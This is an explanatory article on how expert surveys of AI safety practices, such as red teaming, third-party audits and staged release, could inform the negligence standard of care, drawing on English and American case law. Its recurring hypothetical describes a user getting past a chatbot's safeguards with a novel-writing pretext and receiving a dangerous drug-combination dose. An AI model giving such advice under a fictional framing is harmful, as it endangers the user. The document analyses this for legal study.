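# Expert surveys on AI safety practices as evidence of accepted professional practice

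## Why would a court want to know what AI experts think developers should do?

Researchers have surveyed AI specialists, including academics, policy specialists and AI company staff, about which safety practices AI companies should follow. These practices range from testing a model for dangerous abilities before release to letting outside auditors examine it. The results may matter when someone sues a developer, meaning a company that trains and releases advanced general-purpose AI models, because a judge or jury may have to decide how careful a competent developer would have been. A survey of people in the field seems like a direct way to find out.

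Suppose a developer's staff spend a month red teaming a chatbot, which means trying to make it misbehave in order to find its weaknesses. The developer then releases it without inviting outsiders to test it. A user tells the chatbot he is writing a novel and asks how a character might combine two prescription drugs to sleep better. He takes the dose it describes and ends up in hospital. He sues, arguing that outside testers would have found the novel-writing trick in an afternoon.

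At trial, his expert, a former safety researcher at a rival company, testifies that the field considers outside red teaming essential. The developer's expert, a computer science professor, testifies that the field considers a good in-house team sufficient. Both experts have strong credentials and are paid by the side that called them, but neither can tell the jury how many of their colleagues agree.

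### Negligence and the standard of care

Negligence is the part of civil law that makes people pay for harm they cause through carelessness. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers backed by the UK Ministry of Justice, published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a statement of how English law applies to AI. According to *AI liability*, a summary of the statement by the law firm A&O Shearman, a claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and fell short of the required standard, that this failure caused the loss, and that the loss was foreseeable enough. American courts use much the same elements.

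The standard of care is the level of care the law requires of the defendant. Courts usually determine it by asking what a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have done. The two experts in the chatbot case disagree only about this element, so the user could still lose the case even after prevailing on it. The taskforce thinks it unlikely, for instance, that the developer of a general-purpose model owes any duty for harm from uses nobody could have foreseen.

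The question of reasonable care is likely to come up often in the United States. Ramakrishnan points out in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers at present. State courts have not settled whether software counts as a product, which would bring it under the separate and partly stricter rules for defective goods.

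Jurors can judge what is reasonable when the facts are familiar. Most have some idea how soon a shop should mop up a spill, but not how long a company should attack its own chatbot to find faults before releasing it, or whether outsiders would find faults that employees miss. People who do this work know which tests exist, what they cost and what they tend to catch, so courts look to them for guidance. According to an article in Lawfare, an outlet on law and security, courts generally treat a failure to follow an industry's safety standards, customs and best practices as strong evidence of negligence. Custom is not conclusive in an ordinary industry, though, because the whole industry may be careless.

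Doctors have had a more generous rule. Peters writes in *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care* that for most of the twentieth century, American scholars agreed that customary medical practice was itself the standard of care. Lawyers defended this rule by arguing that lay jurors should not condemn what most physicians do, and that physicians could be trusted to put patients ahead of money. In 1985 the Arizona Supreme Court relied on the second argument to explain why doctors may set their own standard and automotive engineers may not.

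An AI developer under commercial pressure to release looks much more like the carmaker. Even so, some legal scholars, including Chinmayi Sharma and Bryan Choi, have proposed a professional standard for AI developers modeled on the one for doctors. Under such a standard, the field's opinion would carry more weight than it does in ordinary negligence.

### Conduct, endorsement and acceptance

When the experts in the chatbot case say that the field agrees with them, they could be making any of three claims. The claim could be about custom, which is what developers actually do; endorsement, which is what people in the field say developers should do; or acceptance, which is what those people would regard as competent work even if they would have done it differently themselves.

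One person can give different answers about what professionals should do, what they actually do, and what counts as incompetent. A structural engineer may believe that owners should have every footbridge inspected yearly, but inspect her own clients' bridges every two years because that is what they will pay for. If a colleague inspected every three years, she might call him a bit slack, but she would not testify that he was incompetent.

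In medicine, what doctors endorse can differ widely from what they do. Peters cites research finding that nearly half of physicians do not follow clinical practice guidelines. Fifteen years after a major study showed that strict control of blood sugar reduces the complications of diabetes, only one diabetic patient in four was getting the recommended number of tests each year. A poll of doctors during those years would presumably have found broad support for the tests, even though most patients were getting fewer than recommended.

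The legal test determines which of these a court needs. Where custom sets the standard, courts look at what practitioners actually do, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court has affirmed that customary care "need not be scientifically tested or proven effective". The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers whose restatements of the law many US courts follow, has drafted a different rule for medicine. As of early 2024, the draft defined the standard as the care that similar providers regard as competent, and its commentary accepted that prevailing practice may fall short of that. English law applies a similar standard to professionals, the *Bolam* test, which protects a defendant whose practice a responsible body of competent practitioners accepts.

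None of these rules requires practitioners to do what an ideal practitioner would. But the distinction between the legal standard and the ideal is less clear in court because, as Peters notes, many American judges let experts testify that care was "acceptable" or "appropriate" without any reference to what other doctors do.

Suppose that nine in ten AI specialists say developers should bring in outside red teamers. That helps the injured user, because it suggests that the precaution was well known when the developer released the chatbot and that informed people thought it worth taking. But the same specialists might also say that a month of serious in-house red teaming is competent work. In that case, the developer has the stronger argument under any test based on whether professionals accept a practice. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues,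 2023) reports a survey of endorsement, in which respondents agreed or disagreed with statements about what the companies should do. That suited the survey's aim of helping to establish best practices, but a court applying a competence test would be using the answers to decide a different question, whether what the developer actually did was competent.

### Why the answer is hard to find for AI

A lawyer who wants to know what practices cardiologists accept can consult a licensing board, guidelines from specialist societies and many practising cardiologists. AI has little of this. Nobody needs a licence to train a model, and no board can bar a careless researcher from practising.

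The field also hasn't settled on a code of practice. Companies began publishing their own policies on severe risks in September 2023. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, counted twelve of them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found common ground among them, but each company wrote its own and adopted it voluntarily. California and New York have since passed laws that require developers of the most advanced models to have safety frameworks and report incidents. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, there is no single authoritative standard of care at the federal level, and courts will probably piece one together from industry practice, companies' internal policies, voluntary frameworks and expert testimony.

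Another article in Lawfare describes how long efforts to define "reasonable" development of ordinary software ended in sharply divided factions, with little evidence that any faction's method was safer than the rest. If the same happens in AI safety, different groups of experts may accept different practices, with no single standard for the whole field.

Frontier AI also has few developers. Ramakrishnan says a handful of companies dominate it, and names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. With five companies, a custom is whatever three or four of them happen to be doing, and one change of policy can create or end it. The people who know most about pre-release testing tend to be current or former employees of the defendant or its competitors, and much of what they know is confidential. A practice can also go from rare to routine between a model's release and the trial, but the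 court has to judge the developer by what was reasonable at release.

### What a survey adds to a hired expert

Lawyers choose experts who will help their side. If 95% of a field thinks one thing and 5% the opposite, each side can still find a credible witness, and the field will seem evenly split to the jury. Cross-examination can't always correct this, because the witnesses may not know the true split either. Peters writes that medical experts often have no way of knowing what fraction of doctors would have acted as the defendant did. Peters also reports that one physician-lawyer concluded that proving a medical custom reliably would take a national survey.

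A survey shows how many people agreed out of how many answered. With one, an expert witness can replace "Most of my colleagues would insist on it" with a figure that the other side can check and attack. The injured user could use a survey to show that his expert speaks for more than a faction, and the developer could use one to show that competent people accept in-house testing. The developer would need this evidence more if courts adopted a proposal by Ramakrishnan, under which a plaintiff could reach the jury by showing only that a model had clearly malfunctioned, without expert evidence of carelessness.

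Schuett and colleagues invited 92 people to take their survey, and 51 answered. Of those respondents, 98% agreed that the companies should carry out red teaming. On a statement that all 51 answered, 98% is 50 people, or about 54% of those invited, so a majority of the invited group would have agreed even if everyone who didn't respond disagreed. Nobody has an agreed list of everyone competent to judge, so the share of that wider group these 50 people make up is unknown.

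These surveys cover a fairly stable set of practices, including red teaming, pre-deployment evaluations, third-party audits and staged release. A *pre-deployment evaluation* tests a model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour before release, for example by checking whether the chatbot will work out a harmful drug combination when asked. In a *third-party audit*, an outside body assesses a model or a company. For example, a testing firm with no stake in the chatbot might review the month of in-house red teaming and report on how good it was. *Staged release* means limiting a model to a few users or uses at first and widening access as confidence in its safety grows. The developer might have offered the chatbot to a thousand volunteers with medical questions blocked, then lifted the block after some months without trouble.

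The vocabulary of the surveys themselves is just as compact.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling frame | The list of people from whom a survey's respondents come | The 92 specialists whom Schuett and colleagues invited |
| Purposive sample | Respondents whom the researchers pick for their expertise, with no random draw | Schuett and colleagues chose sectors, then organisations, then individuals, going by publications and job roles |
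| Response rate | The share of invited people who answered | 51 of 92, or 55.4% |
| Five-point agreement scale | A set of answers running from strong disagreement to strong agreement, which researchers often turn into numbers | "Strongly disagree" counts as −2, "neither agree nor disagree" as 0 and "strongly agree" as 2 |
| Vignette | A short description of a concrete case that respondents judge | The chatbot case above, followed by the question "Did this developer act competently?" |

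### Whether any court has used one

A limited search on 6 December 2026 found no court decision or pleading that relies on a survey of AI safety practices. The search covered news and web pages but no court databases, so it could have missed a filing that attracted no attention.

Many suits have been filed against AI developers, but few have got far enough for a court to rule on what a careful developer would have done. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that litigates against technology companies, announced three new suits against OpenAI on 16 October, alleging negligence that led to the death of a fifteen-year-old and to mental health harms. In the best-known earlier case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida declined in 2025 to dismiss the claims, and in January 2026 the press reported that the defendants had agreed to settle it along with four related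 cases. Evidence about the views of a whole field tends to come in late, when the parties exchange expert reports, so a case that settles early may never include it.

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco, in the most sweeping suit so far. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on California's law against unfair business practices, so the negligence standard of care is not directly at issue. The plaintiffs assert early on that the companies' own warnings have the support of "science and independent experts in the field", a claim that a survey could back with a number. Their opening paragraphs instead quote executives, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who estimated a roughly 25% chance that things go very badly. Hetzscholdt's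 (2026) commentary on the 63-page complaint, *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, likewise describes a case that relies on statements by company executives and researchers and on reports of incidents. This choice makes sense for a plaintiff, because a company would find it harder to disown its own chief executive's statements than to dispute who took part in a survey.

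In England, the taskforce's statement is the nearest thing to official guidance. It does not bind judges, but the law firm Mills & Reeve expects it to be influential (*FutureProof*, 2026). According to A&O Shearman, the taskforce expects courts to look to industry guidance, expert evidence, and how the defendant chose and tested its model. A&O Shearman's account does not mention surveys, but an expert witness could presumably cite one as part of the basis for an opinion.

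American courts may already be using published frameworks to define the standard of care in negligence cases. According to *Incentives or Obligations?*, a review of voluntary AI standards by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, they are doing so with documents such as the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency.

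## What have experts said about particular safety practices?

Three published surveys supply most of the figures that a lawyer could put to an expert witness about AI safety practices, though there may be others. One team asked whether AI companies should adopt a practice, another asked whether it would reduce a particular risk, and the most recent survey was about when a company should take extra precautions. An expert can think that companies should adopt a practice and, without contradiction, doubt that it would do much to reduce a particular risk.

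### Should companies do it?

Schuett and colleagues ran their survey from 26 April to 8 May 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) described the survey as the only earlier study of expert consensus on AI safety practices.

The survey asked respondents to rate 50 statements of the form "AGI labs should...". Schuett and colleagues defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks, and AGI labs as companies trying to build it, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They also included Microsoft and Meta because those companies do similar research. They took the statements from what the companies already did or had announced, from proposals in the literature and from talks with colleagues. Respondents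 had to answer 30 statements and could skip the other 20, which received 36 to 39 answers each. The answers are quick reactions, since the median respondent took 11 minutes, or about 15 seconds per statement.

On average, 85.2% of those who answered a statement agreed with it. Respondents disagreed in only about a hundred of the 2,285 ratings (4.5%).

Seven practices tied for the most support, with 50 of the 51 respondents agreeing with each. Four are steps for companies to take before releasing a powerful model: assessing its risks, testing it for dangerous capabilities, commissioning third-party audits, and commissioning red teams. Two apply after release: restricting how people can use the model and monitoring what they do with it. The seventh is reviewing research for possible harms before publishing it.

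The full red-teaming statement is that companies should commission *external* red teams before deploying powerful models. This is very nearly what the injured user's expert told the jury in the chatbot case, so the statement helps the user more than its short title suggests. The developer's expert could reply that none of the 50 statements addressed whether a good in-house team is enough.

Because so many respondents agreed, the strength of their agreement is more informative than the totals. Of the 51 respondents, 47 strongly agreed with assessing risks before release. Staged release, which the researchers called staged deployment, also had the agreement of 47 respondents (92%), but only 25 agreed strongly. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average was 1.9 for risk assessment and 1.3 for staged release. Schuett and colleagues suspect that respondents agreed less strongly with staged release because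 the right way to release a model depends on the circumstances. If so, many respondents might accept that a careful company could sometimes release a model to everyone at once.

Support was weaker again, with an average of 1.0, for the statement that companies should treat internal deployments like external ones by assessing the risks first. An internal deployment is a company's own use of its model, for instance to write code. Of the 36 people who answered, 28 agreed, but only ten of them strongly.

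The statement that companies should notify other labs before deploying powerful models had the lowest average, 0.4. It was the only statement without majority agreement. Of 38 people, 16 (42%) agreed, five disagreed, 11 neither agreed nor disagreed, and six said they didn't know, so the low score reflects indecision more than opposition.

Those "I don't know" answers can change a result substantially. Of the 51 respondents, 29 (57%) agreed that companies should adopt an enterprise risk management framework, a company-wide system for tracking and controlling risks. But 13 said they didn't know, and Schuett and colleagues think that many of them had never heard of the frameworks named as examples. Among respondents who gave a view, 76% agreed. Both figures are correct, so a lawyer would probably quote the one that helps their client's case.

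Respondents also suggested 50 practices that the researchers had left out, nearly all of them suggested by just one person each. The suggestions included protecting whistleblowers, which scored well in the next team's survey.

### Would it work?

Uuk and colleagues came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, and from three research institutions. They searched the literature for measures that companies could take, had 15 people at a conference in June 2024 rate 37 of them, and used the results to cut the list to 27. They then approached 303 specialists, and 76 (25%) answered. Some worked on AI safety in general, and others studied how AI affects critical infrastructure, democracy, discrimination, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks.

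Each specialist rated how far they agreed that a measure would effectively reduce a given risk if the providers of large general-purpose models adopted it. Everyone rated the measures for all four risks, which were drawn from the European Union's AI Act, giving 108 ratings per person. A specialist in discrimination therefore also gave a view on nuclear risks.

Uuk and colleagues told respondents to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it. They wanted to separate the value of a measure from the difficulty of enforcing it, which makes sense for people drafting a law. But the defendant in a negligence case may not have been subject to such a law or regulator, and a respondent who values audits under a strict regulator may think much less of audits that a company arranges for itself.

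Overall, respondents were most likely to agree that three measures would be effective. Depending on the risk, 70–91% agreed about reporting safety incidents and sharing security information, 70–86% about pre-deployment risk assessments, and 62–87% about third-party audits before deployment. They were clearly less likely to agree about staged release. The figures below combine those who agreed strongly or somewhat, as a share of all 76 respondents.

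| Measure | Disruption of critical sectors | Harm to democratic processes | CBRN and other serious public health risks | Bias and discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting and security information sharing | 91% | 72% | 91% | 70% |
| Pre-deployment risk assessment | 82% | 70% | 86% | 78% |
| Third-party audit before deployment | 79% | 62% | 87% | 79% |
| Staged release | 59% | 51% | 62% | 58% |

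The share of experts who think audits work depends on the harm. An auditor can check before release whether a model gives useful help with a nerve agent, but slow damage to public debate is much harder to find in a test. Some respondents said audits could miss risks that develop gradually. Others pointed out that auditors have no standard methods yet and need to be independent and skilled.

None of the four risks closely matches the harm in the chatbot case. The third includes "other serious risks to public health and safety", but one man's overdose is very different from the society-wide dangers meant in the AI Act. The developer's lawyer could fairly say that nobody asked these experts whether an audit would protect a single user from bad advice about drugs.

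Red teaming was not on the list of 27 either, although several respondents said an audit should include it. Uuk and colleagues asked about external assessment of testing procedure, in which an outside body evaluates how a company tests its models for dangerous capabilities. Between 63% and 83% of respondents thought it would be effective. This measure is the closest to a compromise between the two experts in the chatbot case, because the developer would have kept its in-house red team and paid someone else to check the quality of the team's work.

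In 2023, 92% of respondents said that companies should use staged release, but only 51–62% of respondents in 2024 thought it would be effective. The gap is larger for registering big training runs with a government. In 2023, 78% said that companies should do so, but only 32–46% in 2024 thought it would reduce any one of the four risks. For bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who report faults, the figures were 94% and 41–64%. Different people answered the two surveys, so the change of question may not account for the whole gap. Still, people can agree without much conviction that a company should do something sensible, and they tend to be more careful about predicting results.

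Uuk and colleagues also asked each respondent to pick the ten measures that would together do the most to reduce the risks. Respondents can approve of all 27 measures in a rating exercise, but here they had to leave 17 out. If they had chosen at random, each measure would have appeared in about 37% of the top tens (10 out of 27).

Third-party audits ranked first by this method, with 64% of respondents including them. Next were incident reporting at 55%, whistleblower protections at 54% and pre-deployment risk assessments at 53%. Staged release got 41%, barely more than it would get by chance, and registering training runs got only 18%. These choices resemble a real company's problem more closely, because limited staff and money force it to leave some precautions out. If a developer audited its model thoroughly but released it to everyone at once, its lawyer could point out that most of these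 experts also left staged release off their lists. This argument is limited because the experts were choosing for effectiveness and weren't asked to consider cost.

The researchers also report that at least 91% of respondents considered every measure technically feasible. They counted everyone who did not tick a box marked "not feasible", including anyone who had no opinion. Only 24 of the 76 respondents commented on feasibility. The result doesn't support a developer's argument that a precaution was impossible at the time, but it doesn't establish that the precaution was easy either.

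### When should a company take extra precautions?

The third survey was about thresholds, which are points fixed in advance beyond which a company has to do more. For instance, a company might decide to add safeguards before releasing any model that tests show can give a beginner real help with a biological weapon. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) worked with the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that advises on economic policy, on *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*. They invited 379 people, 268 of them from the OECD's network of AI experts, and 166 took part between mid-September and mid-October 2024. They published the results in August 2025, about ten months later.

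Participants rated 98 statements on the same scale from −2 to 2 and could skip any of them. About 160 people answered the first questions and only about 113 answered the last. Participants agreed most strongly (1.56) that outsiders should be able to verify whether a model has passed a threshold. They agreed almost as strongly (1.54) that conflicts of interest can affect how thresholds are set. They strongly disagreed that AI companies should set thresholds on their own (−1.43) and leaned against leaving it to governments alone (−0.42).

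A developer may defend itself by showing that it followed its own published safety policy. That may count in its favour, but a plaintiff could use these survey answers to argue that experts in the field never considered the limits a company sets for itself to be enough.

Schuett and colleagues also asked who should check whether a model exceeds a threshold. Accredited third parties scored 1.28. Third parties with or without accreditation scored 0.46, below the 0.79 for companies checking their own models. In 2023, 98% of respondents had endorsed third-party audits, but the statement they were given didn't specify who the auditors would be. So the developer in the chatbot case might reasonably ask which outside testers it should have hired and whether anyone had accredited them.

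Participants wanted companies to check before release (1.46), at regular intervals (1.41) and whenever a new version comes out (1.30). They only weakly supported checking before training begins (0.46).

#### Disclosure

Participants broadly agreed that companies should tell people when a model passes a threshold. Scores were highest for "red lines", which the researchers defined as capabilities so dangerous that no safeguard makes them acceptable. Participants thought that a company whose model crosses a red line should inform its board (1.38), an independent public body (1.35) and the government (1.26). Scores were slightly lower for capability thresholds, where adequate safeguards may make the model acceptable. Support for telling the general public was weaker, at 0.81.

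Legal liability may help to explain why companies would hesitate to disclose the risks they find, even though experts favour disclosure. Schuett and colleagues held a workshop with 21 people while the 2023 survey was still open and asked what stood in the way of best practices. Participants raised liability as one obstacle, because a company's own account of the risks it has found could become evidence against it in court.

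#### Where agreement broke down

Opinions varied most on the statement that some thresholds should be defined by training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. The statement averaged only 0.28. The AI Act uses a compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations to identify models that may pose risks to society as a whole. Compute is easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to what a model can do, and developers can get round a limit by training more efficiently. The experts agreed more (1.20) that compute alone should not determine whether a model poses an unacceptable risk. Few of them would therefore support a developer that skipped safety tests because its model fell under a compute limit.

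Participants also had no settled view on how to set thresholds. Schuett and colleagues offered several possible bases for thresholds expressed as the probability and severity of harm. Expert opinion, limits used in other dangerous industries and weighing costs against benefits all scored about 0.6, while the risks that people accept in daily life, such as driving, scored −0.02. Most participants agreed that nobody can yet estimate these probabilities reliably (1.23), which is part of the difficulty. They were more willing to rely on threat models, which are accounts of how a capability could lead to harm, to set thresholds based on what a model can do (1.05).

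According to the researchers' summary, experts agreed that companies should disclose a breach but not on what else they should do about it. The average scores suggest broader support. Pausing development and release when a model crosses a red line (1.27) and adding safeguards when it passes a capability threshold (1.23) both scored well above telling the public. But participants also agreed that it remains unclear which safeguards would be adequate for a given level of capability (1.13), and they averaged zero on whether passing a risk threshold should lead to a strict rule, such as a ban on release.

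A plaintiff could use these answers to show that a developer should have reacted to a bad test result. If the developer did react, for example by adding a filter, a court could learn almost nothing from the survey about whether the filter was good enough. Schuett and colleagues call their results "suggestive rather than authoritative".

### Who is responsible for reducing the risks?

Participants in the thresholds survey gave only mild support (0.48) to making AI companies primarily responsible for finding and applying adequate safeguards. A year later, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about responsibility for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The study used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. It had three rounds in late 2025 and covered 24 kinds of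 risk, from false information to cyberattacks.

The experts assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governance actors such as governments, regulators and standards bodies. They considered users and the general public the most vulnerable. These results are compatible with the middling score in the thresholds survey, since people can hold companies highly responsible and still want governments to share the job.

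Saeri and colleagues also asked experts how likely each risk was to lead to catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts put the chance above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks if organisations and governments carried on as they were and added no AI-specific safeguards, and for five risks with what the researchers called "pragmatic mitigations". The 10% line is only a convenient point of comparison, and the researchers describe the estimates as summaries of belief, not measured frequencies.

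In court, the study would be most useful for deciding whether a danger was foreseeable. A developer would struggle to argue that nobody in the field foresaw the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks when a panel of this size had rated it among the most severe. The study is much less useful for deciding whether the developer took reasonable care. The experts judged the mitigations as a package, so their estimates don't show how much any one practice, such as an audit or staged release, would contribute. The study's meaning of "responsible" also differs from the legal one. It combines who *can* address a risk, who *should*, and whose failure to act would let the harm happen, so a company might rank high simply because it has the engineers to fix the problem.

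### Do company employees answer differently?

Schuett and colleagues found that AI lab staff supported safety practices more strongly than outsiders did, though a jury might expect the opposite. The 25 lab staff in their survey averaged 1.54 across all the statements, compared with 1.36 for people at nonprofits and think tanks and 1.16 for academics. The difference between lab staff and each of the other groups was statistically significant.

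That result needs checking before anyone relies on it in court. The researchers also published each group's average for every statement, and the plain average of those 50 figures is about 1.4 for both lab staff and academics. The number of academics is also inconsistent, given as 13 in the discussion of the results and 11 in the detailed figures. Respondents could choose more than one sector, which may partly explain these discrepancies, but it's hard to see how the academics' overall average could be as low as 1.16 when they scored higher than that on about 40 of the 50 statements.

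On some statements, lab staff's average answers differed from those of academics and civil society respondents. Lab staff gave less support to notifying a government before releasing a powerful model, averaging 0.5, compared with 1.5 for academics and 1.0 for civil society. They also gave less support to pausing training when a model shows sufficiently dangerous capabilities, averaging 1.4, compared with 1.9 for both other groups. They were much more willing to let researchers from rival labs examine a model before release, averaging 1.2, compared with 0.3 for academics and 0.2 for civil society. None of these differences was statistically significant, and with so few people in each group, only a very large difference would have been.

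The thresholds survey adds some support for the first of these gaps. People from the private sector averaged 0.5 when asked whether a company should notify an independent public body when a model passes a capability threshold, while everyone else averaged 1.3. Private-sector participants also tended to reject using compute to select models for closer scrutiny (−0.2), which the others favoured (0.8). Schuett and colleagues don't give the group sizes, but every average they report for the private sector is a whole number of twelfths, and every one for the rest is a whole number of thirty-thirds, so the comparison probably involves 12 people from the private sector and 33 others. Even so, in two separate surveys, people employed by companies were less enthusiastic than others about reporting to public authorities, which their employers would have to do.

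Uuk and colleagues had only about six respondents from industry, too few for a useful comparison. They did break down the top-ten choices by field of expertise, which helps explain the weak result for staged release. About 17 of the 29 AI safety specialists included it, but only about 14 of the other 47 respondents did. More of both groups chose third-party audits, about 22 of the 29 specialists and about 27 of the other 47. A court would therefore get different answers about staged release depending on whether it asked people who work on AI safety or people who study the areas where AI might do damage.

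### The results side by side

The table below gives the main results for named practices. Percentages count respondents who agreed strongly or somewhat, and averages are on a scale from −2 to 2.

The surveys are not fully independent. Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, led the 2023 survey and the one on thresholds. Noemi Dreksler, of the same institute, worked on the 2023 survey and the 2024 study of effectiveness. The 2024 study also took many of its measures from the 2023 list. Strong results for third-party audits in all three would be more persuasive if unconnected teams had obtained them.

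| Practice | Survey | When | Question asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment risk assessment | Schuett and colleagues | April–May 2023 | Should companies do it? | 98% agreed |
| Pre-deployment risk assessment | Uuk and colleagues | 2024 | Would it effectively reduce the risk? | 70–86% agreed; 53% put it in their top ten |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Schuett and colleagues | April–May 2023 | Should companies do it? | 98% agreed |
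| External red teaming before release | Schuett and colleagues | April–May 2023 | Should companies do it? | 98% agreed |
| Third-party audit before release | Schuett and colleagues | April–May 2023 | Should companies do it? | 98% agreed |
| Third-party audit before release | Uuk and colleagues | 2024 | Would it effectively reduce the risk? | 62–87% agreed; 64% put it in their top ten |
| Checks by accredited third parties | Schuett and colleagues | September–October 2024 | Should they verify whether a model exceeds a threshold? | Average 1.28 |
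| Incident reporting | Schuett and colleagues | April–May 2023 | Should companies do it? | 96% agreed |
| Incident reporting and security information sharing | Uuk and colleagues | 2024 | Would it effectively reduce the risk? | 70–91% agreed; 55% put it in their top ten |
| Staged release | Schuett and colleagues | April–May 2023 | Should companies do it? | 92% agreed |
| Staged release | Uuk and colleagues | 2024 | Would it effectively reduce the risk? | 51–62% agreed; 41% put it in their top ten |
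| Treating internal use like external release | Schuett and colleagues | April–May 2023 | Should companies do it? | 78% of 36 agreed |
| Notifying other labs before release | Schuett and colleagues | April–May 2023 | Should companies do it? | 42% of 38 agreed |
| Pausing development and release | Schuett and colleagues | September–October 2024 | Should companies do it if a model crosses a red line? | Average 1.27 |
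| Public disclosure | Schuett and colleagues | September–October 2024 | Should companies do it if a model exceeds a threshold? | Average 0.81 |

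## How many experts, and which ones, does the law require?

None of the main legal tests sets a percentage. English judges have protected a surgeon who had the support of about eleven colleagues in a field of more than a thousand. The Privy Council, a London court that then heard appeals from Hong Kong, once condemned a practice that nearly every solicitor in Hong Kong followed. Some Australian and American rules require more supporters than the English rule, but they let the court decide how many.

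### The English test and the eleven surgeons

John Bolam had severe depression, and in the 1950s his doctors treated him with electric current strong enough to provoke a fit. They gave him no relaxant drug, and he fractured his hip. According to the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Dr Khoo James and Another v Gunapathy d/o Muniandy and another appeal* (2002), which recounts the case, doctors at the time disagreed about whether to use relaxant drugs or physical restraint. At Bolam's trial in 1957, the judge told the jury that a doctor isn't negligent if he follows "a practice accepted as proper by a responsible body of medical men", even if another body of doctors takes the opposite view. The jury found for the hospital.

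In *Maynard v West Midlands Regional Health Authority*, a patient claimed that two consultants had been wrong to decide on an exploratory operation. Lord Scarman held in the House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, that she could not win just by producing competent professionals who thought the decision wrong if equally competent professionals supported it as reasonable. A judge who merely prefers one respectable body of opinion to the other makes an error of law.

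Neither case settled how small a responsible body could be, a question that came up in *De Freitas v O'Brien*. A spinal surgeon had operated on a patient a second time although neither her symptoms nor her scans clearly showed a trapped nerve. She argued that the surgeons who supported him were a tiny and unrepresentative group. Lawyers usually give the figures as eleven out of more than a thousand. According to Casemine's summary of the judgment, *De Freitas v. O'Brien*, the appeal judges held that whether a body of experts is responsible depends on their reputation and expertise, not their number. The surgeon won, even though the trial judge found that he had falsified his notes of the operation.

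In the Court of Appeal's *De Freitas v O'Brien and Connolly* (1995), the eleven surgeons were 1.1% of a thousand orthopaedic surgeons and neurosurgeons of all kinds, but the percentage depends on whom one counts. The law report lists, among the issues, whether spinal surgery had become a sub-speciality with its own standards. If it had, the eleven were a substantial part of a very small field.

A court would face the same choice with AI between a broad and a narrow definition of the relevant experts. Eleven people who have run red teams at large developers might be 1% of everyone who calls themselves an AI specialist, but a third of those who have done that work. A developer defending a minority practice will want the narrow definition if those insiders support the practice.

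Peer opinion doesn't decide every question in a professional negligence case, even under *Bolam*. The Singapore court cites an English case about cervical smears, in which the judge heard experts and then decided for himself whether abnormal cells were visible on the slides. He then asked whether a competent screener could have missed them. Whether outside testers would have found the novel-writing trick in the chatbot case is a similar question of fact. Since *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), British courts also no longer let doctors' opinion settle which risks a doctor must disclose to a patient.

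### When a judge can reject the experts

For forty years, *Bolam* came close to letting doctors clear one another of negligence. The House of Lords qualified it in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), a case about a two-year-old who suffered brain damage after a doctor failed to come when nurses called. The doctor said she would not have put a tube into his airway even if she had come. Five experts for the family testified that any competent doctor would have inserted the tube, and three for the hospital disagreed.

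Lord Browne-Wilkinson held that a court may reject a body of professional opinion that cannot withstand logical analysis. Experts who defend a practice must have weighed its risks against its benefits and reached a defensible conclusion. He added that judges would rarely have grounds to reject the views of a competent medical expert. The hospital won, although the trial judge had admitted that, as a layman, he found the argument that its experts' view was illogical attractive.

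Lord Browne-Wilkinson relied on two earlier cases in which the defendants lost despite plenty of professional support. In *Hucks v Cole*, several distinguished doctors said that they too would not have given penicillin to a woman with septic spots on her skin. The court still found negligence, because the danger was grave and the remedy was easy and cheap. In *Edward Wong*, a Hong Kong case, solicitors handed over mortgage money in return for a promise that the other side's solicitor would deliver the signed documents later. Almost all local solicitors worked this way, despite the obvious risk that a dishonest solicitor would disappear with the money, as happened in this case.

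The Singapore court divided the *Bolitho* test into two steps. A judge first checks whether the expert considered the competing risks and benefits, and then whether the conclusion is defensible, meaning that it is internally consistent and doesn't contradict known facts. Applying the second step, the court rejected a defence witness's claim that the type of tumour made no difference to the dose of radiation, because a published treatment protocol grouped patients by tumour type.

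English judges have also tried to say what makes an expert's opinion "responsible". In *Hazhar Shally v Imperial College Healthcare NHS Trust* (2023), the High Court repeated guidance from an earlier case, *C v North Cumbria University Hospitals Trust*. Under that guidance, competence comes from qualifications and experience, especially first-hand experience of the conditions in which the defendant worked. A responsible expert avoids extreme positions and makes concessions where they are due. The logic of the opinion matters far more than the expert's competence or responsibility, and an opinion is no longer logical if the expert hasn't updated it to fit the evidence that emerged at trial.

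A head count doesn't show why respondents hold their opinions. Two respondents might both say in-house red teaming is good enough. One has run such a team and thinks that insiders, who can inspect the model and attack it for months, find more than outsiders with two weeks of limited access. The other has only noticed that several companies do it. A judge following *Bolitho* could call only the first respondent's opinion responsible.

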